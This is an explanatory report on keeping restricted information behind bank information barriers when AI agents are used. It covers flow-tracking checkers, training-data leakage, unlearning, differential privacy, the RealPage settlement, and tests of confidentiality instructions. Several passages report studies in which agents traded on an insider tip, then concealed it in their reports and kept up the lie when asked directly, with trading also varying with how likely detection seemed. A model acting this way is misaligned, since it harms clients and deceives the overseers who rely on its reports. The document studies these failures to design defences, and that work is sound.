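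People can't review every email, but a second language model could do it for them. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, using a system called FlowSeal. They studied personal assistants that hold someone's private information, such as a medical diagnosis, while another person tries to get it through ordinary-looking requests. They did not study planted instructions.

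FlowSeal works in four steps:

1. Each protected record carries a label naming its owner.
2. When the agent reads a protected record, software outside the model notes it.
3. When the agent tries to write or share something, the same software stops the call and looks at the recipient. It lets the call through for approved recipients and refuses it for blocked ones.
4. For anyone else, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed text and answers "safe" or "blocked". It doesn't see the conversation, so a misleading story told to the agent doesn't reach it directly.

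Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can reach an unapproved recipient only if the second model makes a mistake, so the strength of the protection depends on that model's error rate.

The FlowSeal evaluation ran 105 scenarios three times each, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. In one group of scenarios, the other person presented the disclosure as joint work on a shared document. An agent whose instructions contained a detailed consent procedure leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items, while FlowSeal leaked 0.5%. When the agent could reveal information by what it kept or deleted, the leak rate fell from 75.6% to 2.3% with FlowSeal. On harmless tasks, FlowSeal succeeded 72.4% of the time, close to the best alternative's 75.9%.

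Shim and colleagues then replaced the second model with a fixed answer.

| What decides about unknown recipients | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always block | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always allow | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| The second model | 0.5% | 72.4% |

In this test, every recipient was unknown and nobody answered requests for consent, so tracking alone would have made the assistant useless. The second model made the assistant usable, but the guarantee is now only probabilistic. The model sometimes missed paraphrases and sometimes blocked messages that only mentioned a record by name. Shim and colleagues also warn that someone could spread a secret over several messages that each look harmless.

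FlowSeal often failed to share information when it should have. In another test, where the owner of the information would have agreed if asked, it completed only 32.7% of disclosures, compared with 61.0–85.6% for the other defences, largely because it asked for consent less often. A low leak rate can partly result from an assistant sharing too little overall.

FlowSeal raised the cost of a run from about 9 cents to about 11 and made it take 37% longer, which most organisations could accept. In a bank, the second model would read the deal memo every time it checked an email, so it would have to run on the advisers' side of the barrier.

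### Is strict tracking worth the lost work?

The case for strict tracking is that a barrier has to hold every time. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* notes that a check that refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. If a bank's agents attempted 200 forbidden disclosures in a year and a checking model missed 2.3% of them, about five would get through, and one is enough for insider trading.

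However, with labels, SPA failed nearly half of the tasks it could do without them, and ending a run at the first violation was even more damaging on AgentDyn. An office will soon drop an assistant that fails at half its tasks, and staff will probably paste the memo into some other tool, where nothing tracks it.

Most of that damage looks avoidable. On Bench-Corp, agents with APPA's rules switched off completed 88–93% of the runs, so enforcing the rules reduced completion very little. However, Kravchenko and colleagues designed that test around recovery. On AgentThreatBench, which other developers built, APPA's completion rate was 13 to 24 points lower than a permissive version's, though some of the misses came from a scorer that looked for exact phrases. The reduction at a bank is likely to fall somewhere in this range and to depend on how often its agents have a good reason to write across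 the barrier.

For an agent that works only for the advisers, that should be rare. One strict label on its whole context would cause few problems, and a compliance officer could approve the exceptions. Finer tracking is worth the added complexity for agents that must deal with both sides, such as one that helps the compliance team. It is better to use a second model to block messages that passed the strict check than to release messages that failed it.

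All of these designs also depend on information being labeled correctly from the start. In the opening example, the adviser's request names Company A. If the agent emails the trading desk before it opens the memo, its context contains nothing with the memo's label, and the check lets the email through. SPA also labels the user's request, and the bank can set that label. For anything typed on the advisers' side, the label should exclude the traders.

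## Restricted data in model training

The controls described so far act when an agent opens a document or afterwards, so they do not cover information already in the model's weights. Restricted information often gets there through fine-tuning, in which engineers train a general-purpose model further on an organisation's own files. Suppose the bank fine-tuned a model on ten years of internal documents to teach it the bank's products and house style, and those documents included the advisers' memo on Company A. When a trader asks whether Company A's shares look cheap, the agent can draw on the memo without opening it, so document permissions do not apply.

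A secret is also harder to remove from a model's weights than from its context. The bank can discard a context, but it uses the same weights to serve every user, and the memo's effect is spread across numbers that also encode everything else the model has learned.

### How much comes back out

The simplest way for a model to leak restricted data is to repeat it verbatim, which is far more likely when a passage occurs often in the training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks*, found that models produce a sequence that occurs ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. A live takeover generates many drafts containing the same sentences, so a model trained on all of them is more likely to reproduce those sentences.

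*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) found that adding more people's personal details, such as email addresses, to the training data made models memorise other people's details more, by as much as 7.5 times in the settings tested. Removing some details could also cause models to memorise others. A model that passes a test for leaks about Company A may therefore fail it after an update, even if nobody has added any information about Company A.

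A model can also reveal information from its training data without repeating it. In a membership inference attack, someone compares the probabilities a model assigns to different texts to guess which ones were in its training data. A trader could complete "Company A agrees to be bought by" with each of ten possible bidders and see which name the model rates as most probable.

Deleting names from training data may not stop a model from working out who or what the data describes. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and it could then state that the city was Paris. Such inference was unreliable with smaller models and more complicated patterns. Still, a model could probably identify a target company more easily from a memo that calls it "Project Heron" but gives its revenue, headquarters and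 number of staff.

### Keeping the data out, or keeping it apart

The safest remedy is to leave restricted files out of training and let the agent retrieve them when a permitted user needs them. The bank loses little, because advisers mostly want facts from a deal file, and retrieval supplies those. The model can learn house style from deals that are already public.

The difficult part is finding every copy. If the bank collects staff conversations for the next round of fine-tuning, the training data will include an adviser's chat about the memo. Under the join rule from the previous section, a model's weights should carry the combined label of everything in its training data. If a bank trains one model on 30 confidential deals, only people cleared for all 30 may use it, and that could be only the general counsel.

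If the advisers need a model trained on their own files, the bank can give each side a separate model. The traders' weights then contain nothing from the memo, so no question can extract it from their model. Two complete models are expensive, so engineers often train an adapter for each side instead, a small set of extra weights that works on top of a shared base model. The base stays unchanged, and each side loads only its own adapter.

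### Switching parts on by permission

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) extended this idea in *Permissioned LLMs*. According to *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), they fine-tune adapters on data divided by domain and activate the ones that match the user's access rights. This selection happens outside the language model, so a persuasive prompt can't change which adapters are active.

People with rights to several domains complicate the design. Engineers can merge the adapters, which may weaken each of them, or train a new adapter on the combined data. Ten domains have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations, so a bank could limit advance training to adapters for the common ones. AC-LoRA, another 2025 design, picks adapters based on the user's permissions and each adapter's relevance to the question, then blends their responses.

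To test whether the switch works, Jayaraman and colleagues measure "access advantage", which is how much better the model does on a domain with the right permissions than without them. They calculate it in two ways, from membership inference and from scores on ordinary tasks, using five public datasets. A large gap shows that the adapter matters, but the model may still contain information about the domain without it, since the base model may already have been trained on public data. A bank should also check that nobody trained the base model on its deal files.

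Some designs keep all the knowledge in one set of weights and train the model to withhold it. SudoLM, for example, unlocks restricted knowledge when the prompt contains a secret key. *Permit* (2026) and *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead alter a shared model's internal signals as it answers. The latter paper argues that dividing up the parameters is impractical, because permission-specific knowledge can hardly be separated from general abilities without damaging the model. This is a good argument against dividing a finished model, but a much weaker one against adapters that engineers trained separately from the start. Only separate adapters guarantee that the restricted data is absent when they are switched off.

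*FlexOlmo* (2025) applies the same principle to larger parts of a model. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each piece of text to some of several blocks of weights, called experts. Engineers normally train all the experts together, which mixes their knowledge. In FlexOlmo:

1. A general expert learns from public data.
2. Each data owner trains another expert on its own closed dataset, without sharing the data.
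3. The developers join the experts through a router, with no further joint training.
4. Whoever runs the model can include or exclude any expert, again without retraining.

The developers tested FlexOlmo on public data and seven specialised sets that stood in for closed ones. Adding the separately trained experts to the one trained on public data improved results by an average of 41% in relative terms. FlexOlmo also beat earlier ways of merging models by 10.1% on average. It did better than a standard mixture of experts that used all the data together and the same amount of computing, so keeping the data apart did not reduce performance in that test.

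Those scores measure ability, not how well the training data is protected. An expert that is switched on can still repeat that data to anyone using it. An expert also has to be removed whole, so if the advisers' expert covers 20 clients and one of them withdraws its files, the bank has to retrain the expert on the other 19.

### Unlearning

If the shared model has already been trained on the memo, the bank can go back to a version from before that training and retrain it without the memo. Unlearning is meant to avoid this retraining. In a typical method, engineers train the current model a little further to make it less likely to produce the memo's content, while trying to keep its other answers unchanged.

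After a bank tries to remove a confidential deal memo from a model, the model should behave like one that was never trained on the memo. The bank rarely has such a model for comparison, and if it did, it would use that one instead. Testers therefore ask about the deal and check that the answers are wrong or empty. An empty answer may mean that the information is gone, or only that the model no longer produces it in reply to those questions.

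*Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. That figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. A bank could therefore test the full model, approve it, and then restore the information it meant to remove by compressing the model for release. Anyone who can query the model from both before and after unlearning may also work out what the bank wanted removed.

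Unlearning is still worth trying as a stopgap while the bank retrains the model, but it is a poor basis for telling a client that its information has been removed from it.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one record can affect the result of training. During training, engineers cap each document's influence on the weights and add random noise. Let M be the training process, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one document. The process satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

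P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. With ε = 1, including the memo can multiply the chance of any result by at most e, about 2.7. The guarantee also covers the model's later answers, because questioning the model can't weaken it. Practical versions usually allow a small extra probability, δ, that the limit fails.

A deal usually appears in more than one document. If k documents mention it, the limits multiply, so the combined epsilon is k times as large. Suppose a model trained without any of these documents would name Company A as a target once in a million answers.

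| Documents that mention the deal | Combined epsilon | Largest possible factor | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 5 | 5 | 148 | About 1 in 6,700 |
| 40 | 40 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | No limit |

With 40 documents, the model could name Company A every time without violating the guarantee. It may not do so, since this is a worst-case bound, but the bound is now too weak to be useful.

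The bank can instead treat the whole deal as one record and set ε = 1 for all 40 documents together. Someone then has to find every email that belongs to the deal, and the heavier noise will probably make the model worse. The advisers also can't learn much about the deal from a model that behaves almost the same whether or not it was trained on the deal's documents.

Differential privacy also lets a model learn patterns that many records share. Between competitors, those patterns may be what an information barrier should protect. For example, a landlord who wants to know how far rents can rise doesn't need any particular rival's lease if a model has learned from thousands of them.

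### RealPage's rent software

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest US provider of commercial software that recommends rents for ordinary apartment buildings. In August 2024 the Justice Department and a group of states sued it under antitrust law, and in January 2025 they added six property managers as defendants. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that two RealPage products, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar, drew on competing landlords' rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Much of this data allegedly came from the programs that landlords used to collect rent and track repairs. RealPage allegedly used it both to train its models and to calculate each day's recommendations, so competitors' confidential data could influence a landlord's rents without the landlord seeing it.

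In the complaint, prosecutors also objected to features that made it easier for recommended rents to rise than to fall, and to meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said one landlord had told RealPage about raising rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software.

RealPage and the Justice Department filed a settlement on 24 November 2025. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) has separate rules for "runtime operation", meaning anything the software does while it runs, and "model training", meaning any analysis of data to create or adjust a model.

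| | When the software runs | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Competing landlords' nonpublic data | Forbidden, with two narrow exceptions | Allowed if at least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
| Rents in those data | Forbidden, with the same exceptions | Mainly for one model, which predicts whether a tenant will accept an approved renewal offer |
| Location | Borrowed data must come from outside the local market | No finer than a state for three existing models, or the whole country for new ones |

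One exception allows the use of data from elsewhere for a building with less than two years of history, if its owner has no comparable building. The other allows limited use of survey data from before 30 September 2024.

The Justice Department based the age limit on typical lease lengths. Most leases run for 12 months and only about 7% run longer, so year-old data mostly describe agreements that have ended. To simplify checking, the judgment treats every lease in a database copy at least 16 months old as inactive. A few of these leases will still be active. For example, a 24-month lease signed 17 months ago could appear in such a copy with seven months left.

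A bank shouldn't use the 12-month figure for deal files. Rent data becomes outdated gradually, but news of a takeover stops being secret when the companies announce it, and an abandoned bid may stay sensitive for years. The department called the right limits a matter of "industry- and fact-specific analysis". Compliance should decide when each deal file can be released for training, rather than releasing it automatically on a set date.

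The judgment also requires RealPage to retrain any model whose training data break the new rules. Otherwise, the company could have stopped feeding in recent leases but kept using models already trained on them. A monitor appointed for three years checks compliance, and the department may inspect the code.

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit, doubted that this was enough. RealPage may keep collecting landlords' private data, since the judgment mainly limits how it uses them. The institute argued that RealPage could combine year-old private data with fresh local figures from public sources such as Zillow and still produce pricing rules that push rents up. It also complained that a landlord may enter what it knows about a rival and the software may use this to recommend that landlord's rents. But the judgment bars RealPage from using such entries in training or passing them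 on to other landlords.

RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. Its lawyer told ProPublica that the company believed its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. The company had previously said it trained its models on older data, and it described its products as "already, or imminently will be, aligned" with the terms, according to Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims*. If so, the training rules may have changed less in practice than the department's announcement suggested.

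The Justice Department received eight public comments and stood by the settlement in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026). A federal judge then approved it, Dixon (2026) reported on 19 May in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The settlement doesn't by itself end the states' claims. RealPage argued that it made them moot, and the states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In a separate case brought by renters, a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, Strupp (2026) reported in November in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

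In July 2026 the Justice Department proposed stricter training rules for Willow Bridge, one of the property managers it had sued, which runs more than 240,000 apartments. The terms, described in the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), would bar Willow Bridge's own pricing software from using outsiders' nonpublic data of any age, either in training or when it runs. The software also could not pool rents from different owners among Willow Bridge's clients. If the company bought pricing software instead, the vendor must not have trained the algorithm on data from outside Willow Bridge. That would apparently rule out a version of AIRM trained on rivals' year-old leases, which RealPage's own judgment allows.

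## Whether models obey an instruction not to use what they know

Restricted information can end up in an agent's context despite every earlier control. An adviser may paste the takeover memo into the wrong chat, or the bank may use the same agent to answer the trading desk's questions and to help compliance, which needs to know about the bid for Company A. The only remaining protection is then an instruction to the agent, such as "Do not use or reveal confidential deal information."

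No software enforces an instruction not to use certain information. The instruction is text in the model's context that makes some outputs less likely, and other text can outweigh it, such as a warning that a trading desk must make money this quarter. Only experiments can show how often the instruction works. Some test whether an agent acts on information it should ignore, and others test whether it passes information to people who should not have it.

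### The Apollo Research experiment

The best-known test of whether an agent will act on a forbidden tip dates from 2023. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, had GPT-4 play the investment manager of an invented company. GPT-4 was then one of the strongest models but is now long out of date. The researchers told the agent that trades on inside information were not approved. While it was under pressure to produce better results, a colleague told it about an unannounced merger. The agent could buy the shares anyway, and afterwards it had to explain its trade to a manager.

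In the experiment's best-known runs, GPT-4 traded on the tip and left it out of the report, although the prompt contained no instruction to lie. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) notes that the probability of the trade changed substantially as the agent's instructions ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging the behaviour, while the market opportunity and the pressure to perform stayed the same.

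A researcher at the Bank of Italy described failed attempts to replicate the trade before the team, by its own account, succeeded. The resulting paper, *Chat Bankman-Fried* by Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, tests a different breach. A model plays the chief executive of a financial firm and can misappropriate customers' assets to repay the firm's debts. The paper does not test whether the model lies about it afterwards. Models differed widely in how often they misappropriated the assets. Changes to risk tolerance, expected profit and regulation affected them as economic theory predicts, but changes to corporate governance did not. Describing a bank's governance arrangements in a prompt will therefore probably do little to prevent such breaches.

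### The same tip, with other models

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the insider-trading scenario on seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. Public analysis recommended holding the shares, so the tip was the obvious reason to buy. They combined four sets of instructions with five kinds of pressure and ran each combination 100 times per model. Single agents made the insider trade in 35.4% of runs overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 14.7% to 59.7%.

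The "ethical" instructions explicitly told the agent to act lawfully, avoid deception and refuse any action involving MNPI. The "ruthless" instructions told it to maximise its objective even if that required deception. The table shows how often agents traded when the scenario threatened layoffs, the firm's closure and the agent's deletion.

| Instructions | Single agent traded | Team of three agents traded |
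|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 10% | 91% |
| Neutral | 32% | 97% |
| Maximise profit | 46% | 98% |
| Ruthless | 77% | 96% |

For a single agent, the ethical instructions cut the rate to about a third of that with neutral ones, but one run in ten still ended in a trade that could be illegal at a real bank.

Single agents also responded to the risk of getting caught, trading in 22.1% of runs when the scenario said that regulators were watching closely and in 45.4% when it said that detection was unlikely. In one version, the agent first rejected the tip on legal and ethical grounds and recorded that nobody should use it, but agents still traded in 33.1% of runs. The rate was 35.0% when the earlier refusal had cited only the risk of punishment. A bank would therefore gain little by having its agent confirm the rules at the start of each session.

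When single agents did trade, 90.8% of their reports concealed or misrepresented the role of the tip. When a manager then asked directly whether they had known about the merger beforehand, 96.5% of the agents that had filed a misleading report kept up the deception. One Llama model attributed its purchase to market trends and technical indicators.

The figures for teams need more caution. In each team, one agent gathered information, a second recommended a strategy, and a third decided and reported. Teams traded in 68.2% of runs across all conditions, nearly twice the rate for single agents. But the first agent's job was to pass on relevant public and private signals, so it shared the tip with the others. Some of the increase probably comes from that job description rather than from teamwork itself. Real organisations do write job descriptions like this for their agents, though, and a general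 instruction to behave ethically did not override it.

All seven models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these percentages do not predict how often a current commercial agent would trade. They are better evidence of how much the same model's behaviour can change when only the instructions or the pressure change.

### Does it matter whether the model meant it?

Shkolnikov objects to reading intent into such results. The prompt supplies the role, the goal and the pressure, so a model that conceals a trade may only be continuing the story it was given. A model can also rate the honest answer as more likely and still produce the false one when it picks words at random.

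To separate these explanations, Shkolnikov tested two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, measuring before each answered how strongly it favoured concealing the tip. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager did not know about the tip than when the manager already knew. This suggests that the chance to mislead someone influenced the models. Adding a cover story to a prompt that already supplied a goal and a reason to conceal raised the preference by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

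The averages don't show how much the effect depended on the question's wording. The manager's ignorance raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 59 points when the question was phrased positively, but by only 8 points when it was phrased negatively. For Qwen, the increases were 25 points and 1 point.

The model's intent matters little for an information barrier, because a client whose secret has influenced the bank's trades is no better off if the model was only role-playing. Shkolnikov's experiments are more useful as a warning about testing, because a bank that tested only the negative phrasing would have concluded that Qwen was almost unaffected.

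### Deciding what a colleague or customer should see

Most office leaks involve an agent putting information in an email or answer to someone who should not have it, rather than trading on it. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested for such leaks with agents that handled customer records for an invented company. The agents were supposed to refuse requests for another customer's contact details or orders, internal sales figures, and confidential company knowledge, such as unpublished pricing strategies.

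With ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 3% of these requests. The researchers then explicitly instructed agents to decline requests for sensitive information. The table gives results for single questions about a company that sells to other businesses. "Tasks completed" is the average score on two kinds of ordinary customer-facing work.

| Model | Refusals without guidelines | Refusals with guidelines | Tasks completed without guidelines | Tasks completed with guidelines |
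|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |

The near-zero refusal rates without guidelines are less worrying, because nobody had told the agents which information was confidential. An agent that doesn't refuse may also look for the record and not find it, in which case it leaks nothing. The refusal rates with guidelines are more worrying. The model that refused most often still ignored an explicit rule more than a third of the time, and the model that was best at the ordinary work ignored it three times out of four. In longer conversations, GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell to 47.9%, perhaps because the rule had less influence as the conversation went on.

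These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones probably follow such a rule more often, but more recent tests still find substantial leaks when the agent has to judge for itself what a recipient should see.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 simulated office tasks. In one, a data scientist asks her agent to email her department head to ask for money for more computing power. The agent's searches turn up usage figures that support the request, but also show that she plays video games while the system is down. Each task normally had four items the email needed and four it should leave out.

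GPT-5 included at least one sensitive item in 27.8% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, 15.8%, but conveyed only 53% of the needed items. Grok-3 conveyed 95% of the needed items and leaked at least one sensitive item in 50.9% of tasks. Models that conveyed more of the needed items also tended to leak more.

Fu and colleagues then told GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information. Violations fell from 27.8% to 21.3% of tasks, but the share of needed items conveyed also fell, from 93% to 81%. Over 100 tasks, each with four sensitive items and four needed ones, the agent would withhold about 9 more sensitive items and about 48 more needed ones, so the instruction mostly made it say less. A more detailed prompt, which told the agent to consider who was sending each item to whom, preserved more of the useful content, but violations still occurred in 22.1% of tasks.

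Ordinary users can also unintentionally undo the effect of such instructions. GPT-5 leaked more when the simulated user asked for a thorough and concrete answer. When the user listed useful sources without first checking them for sensitive material, violations nearly doubled and the emails conveyed less of the information they needed to.

The correct answers in these tests are partly a matter of opinion. Human reviewers agreed with Fu and colleagues' labels 82.5–95% of the time, so a reasonable employee might have shared some of the items counted as violations. An information barrier is usually clearer, since a trader is either allowed to know about a bid or not.

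### Several rules at once

Clear rules do not help much if the model has to combine several of them. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* describes OrgAccess, a synthetic test of staff permissions in which the model reads a user's permissions and decides whether a request should get full, partial or no access. Mistral Small 3.1 was right 66% of the time with one permission to consider, 49% with three and only 22% with five, where choosing among the three answers at random would have done better. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher, but their scores also fell sharply with five permissions.

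A result below chance suggests that the low score is partly due to the answer key. Mistral Small 3.1 had itself generated most of the questions and answers, which experts then reviewed. Still, an access-control program could easily apply the same five permissions, so a bank has no good reason to use a language model for that calculation.

### Leaks that accumulate

A model that rarely leaks information in any one task can still leak a lot over time. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave models the stored memories of ten invented people, with about 147 facts on each, and asked them to write messages to landlords, employers, doctors and others. A fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another. One message to a landlord about lease terms mentioned that the tenant's nursing licence was suspended.

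The main measure was the share of a person's facts that a model ever revealed to someone who should not have them. For GPT-5, this share rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each prompt five times, the share reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. The other models ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o also left out more than half of the necessary facts. More cautious prompts again reduced both leaks and useful content.

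If a model reveals a fact with probability p each time, and the runs are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1%, the chance is about 63% after 100 runs and 87% after 200.

Newer memory software has not removed the problem. *HEAMS* (2026) compared several ways of supplying an agent with stored facts across 729 tasks. With all the facts in the context, the agent leaked 50.8% of those it should have withheld. MilaMem, a memory system, reduced this to 35.3%, and adding a gate that recalls facts only when a task needs them reduced it to 16.7%. The gated version supplied only 57.5% of the permitted facts, compared with 96.5% when everything was in the context, but it gave a helpful answer without any leak in 46% of tasks, compared with 29%. The improvement came from restricting what reached the context, not from asking the model to be more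 careful with it.

*PiSAs* (2026), a test of systems that serve several people, found that information that reached the wrong user was more often relevant to the task than irrelevant to it. The deal memo would be a similar case. It is highly relevant to a question about Company A, so a model that judges only by relevance would probably use it.

### Training a model to hold back

If instructions are unreliable, developers can try to train restraint into the model. Onyame and colleagues did this in three steps:

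1. They fine-tuned a small model on general examples of honest behaviour, none of which involved insider trading.
2. They gave a second, usually larger, model similar training and had it write answers of its own.
3. At each step of those answers, they adjusted the second model's word probabilities towards those of the small honest model.

Across all conditions, the share of single-agent runs that ended in both a trade and sustained deception fell from 31% to 16% after the ordinary honesty training, and to 6% after the full procedure. When the scenario included a threat of closure and the instructions were ethical, insider trades fell from 10% to 2% for single agents and from 91% to 6% for teams. The models lost little general ability, dropping by at most about three points on the three standard tests.

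These are large improvements, especially since the training never mentioned the forbidden trade. But most of the protection disappeared when the instructions didn't state the rule. With neutral instructions and the same threat, teams still traded in 55% of runs after training.

Training can also improve a model's judgement about who should receive what. *It Takes Two* (2026) used a small Qwen model on the CIMemories tasks. After 48 tasks, the original model had inappropriately revealed about 26% of the facts, while the trained version stayed below 5%. The model could not have done well by suppressing certain topics, because whether a fact was appropriate to share depended on the recipient.

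Other training can undo such progress. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can weaken its discretion. In its example, a fine-tuned model brings up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. This can happen even when the training data contains nothing harmful. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its house style should therefore repeat its confidentiality tests afterwards, even if it excluded every deal file from the training data.

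Developers can also train a separate model to decide whether the user's role permits an answer. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) tests both this approach and training the answering model itself. Like the second model in FlowSeal, a separate checker can block the agent's output, but it can also make mistakes.

### How much weight an instruction can bear

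One reason to rely partly on the model is that labels cannot cover all sensitive information. Nobody labels the fact that a data scientist plays games during an outage, and no compliance department could list every remark that would embarrass a client. The agent's judgement may be the only control on information like this. The CI-Work results give this view some support, since GPT-5 kept about 89% of the sensitive items out of its messages without any special instruction. A filter that looked only for labels would have let all the unlabelled items through.

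The opposing view, which has stronger evidence, is that a tendency that varies with wording is not a barrier. With the same tip and under the same threat, the same models traded in 10% or 77% of runs depending on their instructions. A bank can fix the wording of its own instructions, but not the wording of traders' questions, other agents' messages or all the documents that enter the context. The result of an access check does not depend on how a request is worded.

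Testing can't easily close this gap. Suppose the bank expects restricted information to reach a trading agent's context 50 times a year and will accept a 5% annual chance of misuse. The model can then misuse it no more than about once in 1,000 occasions. To show this with 95% confidence, the bank would need roughly 3,000 test runs without a failure, and the result would hold only for situations like those tested. A perfect score in 100 runs, the number Onyame and colleagues used for each combination, rules out only failure rates above about 3%. Their best result for a single agent was a 2% failure rate, which would give the bank a 64% chance of at least one insider trade a year. The 2% rate comes from an extreme scenario, so the real risk may be much lower, but the bank would need the tests to know that.

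Telling the model not to use restricted information is still useful as a backup to a stronger control. If a filter let the memo through once in 100 questions and the model misused it 2% of the time, one question in 5,000 would end in misuse. That calculation assumes the two failures are unrelated, which is optimistic. If an adviser saves the memo under an uninformative name and without a label, the filter misses it and the model is less likely to recognise it as restricted.

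An instruction to the traders' agent also has to be vague. "Do not discuss the bid for Company A" would reveal the bid to the agent that must not know about it. The bank can only describe the kind of information to avoid, and the agent must decide whether a particular document qualifies.

The bank should therefore not rely on the model to ignore information from behind a formal barrier once it has read it. If software detects the memo in a trader's session, it can stop the agent, alert compliance, and restart the agent with a context that never contained the memo. Instructions and training are better suited to the many smaller matters that no label covers, where an occasional mistake is embarrassing but does not breach the barrier.

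## Breaches that leave no visible sign, and tests that can reveal them

A bank's trading desk can profit from the planned takeover of Company A even if the deal memo never leaves the advisers' folder. The trader's agent may have worked the deal out from facts it was allowed to read, or picked it up from a figure, a refusal or another agent's request. Every access check works correctly and no message mentions the deal, so the bank sees no sign that its barrier has failed, as it would if software found the memo in the trader's session.

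### Inference from permitted facts

Suppose the trader's agent may read staff travel plans, the visitor list and the meeting-room calendar. In one week, two advisers fly to the city where Company A has its headquarters, its lawyers visit the bank, and the advisers book a large room for the whole weekend. Each fact has many innocent explanations. But suppose 1% of the companies the desk follows are in takeover talks, each clue is five times as likely if Company A is one of them, and the clues are independent. The odds of a deal then rise from 1/99 to

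(1/99) × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 1.26,

which is a probability of about 56%.

Information-flow control doesn't catch this, because the label on each fact permits traders to receive it, and so the combined label does too. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls the problem aggregation inference and says it is unsolved in general. It suggests forbidding certain combinations of sources, recording which sources contributed to each result, and tracking how results depend on one another. In work it cites, a monitor that tracks these dependencies raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%. But someone has to think of a dangerous combination before a rule can forbid it.

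Language models are good at combining clues, and some do it without being asked. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents two small tables, one of them anonymised, with exactly one person in common. The user asked only an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Depending on the type of clue, Claude 4.5 still identified the person in 70–80% of cases, o4-mini in 25–50% and GPT-5 in 0–25%. When the user asked the agent to look for a match, GPT-5's rate rose to 80–90%, so it was able to identify the person but usually refrained when asked an ordinary question.

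An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's rate on the ordinary questions from 77% to 7%, while task completion fell from 97% to 92%. That is a good trade, but it depends on the model following the instruction. The tables were also easy because each had only ten records and a guaranteed match. On harder material, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) estimates that its agents, using the open web, correctly identified at least 9 of 125 people in anonymised interviews.

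The clues may also be spread across several agents. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios in which each agent held a table that was harmless on its own. For example, one agent might hold customer numbers and names, and another customer numbers and purchases. A questioner asked the agents in turn and tried to combine their answers into something sensitive. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, Qwen3-32B agents prevented this in 31.1% of the sensitive cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro agents in 34.1% and GPT-5 agents in 70.5%. Accidental leaks should be much rarer, because this questioner was hostile and had a correct plan from the start.

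The prevention rate rose to 86.5–89.9% when the agents pooled their records of past questions and any one of them could veto an answer. Between 66% and 70% of harmless requests still succeeded. A bank could not copy this method directly, because a pooled record would show the traders' agents what the advisers had been asking about. Its compliance department would have to hold the record and the power to veto.

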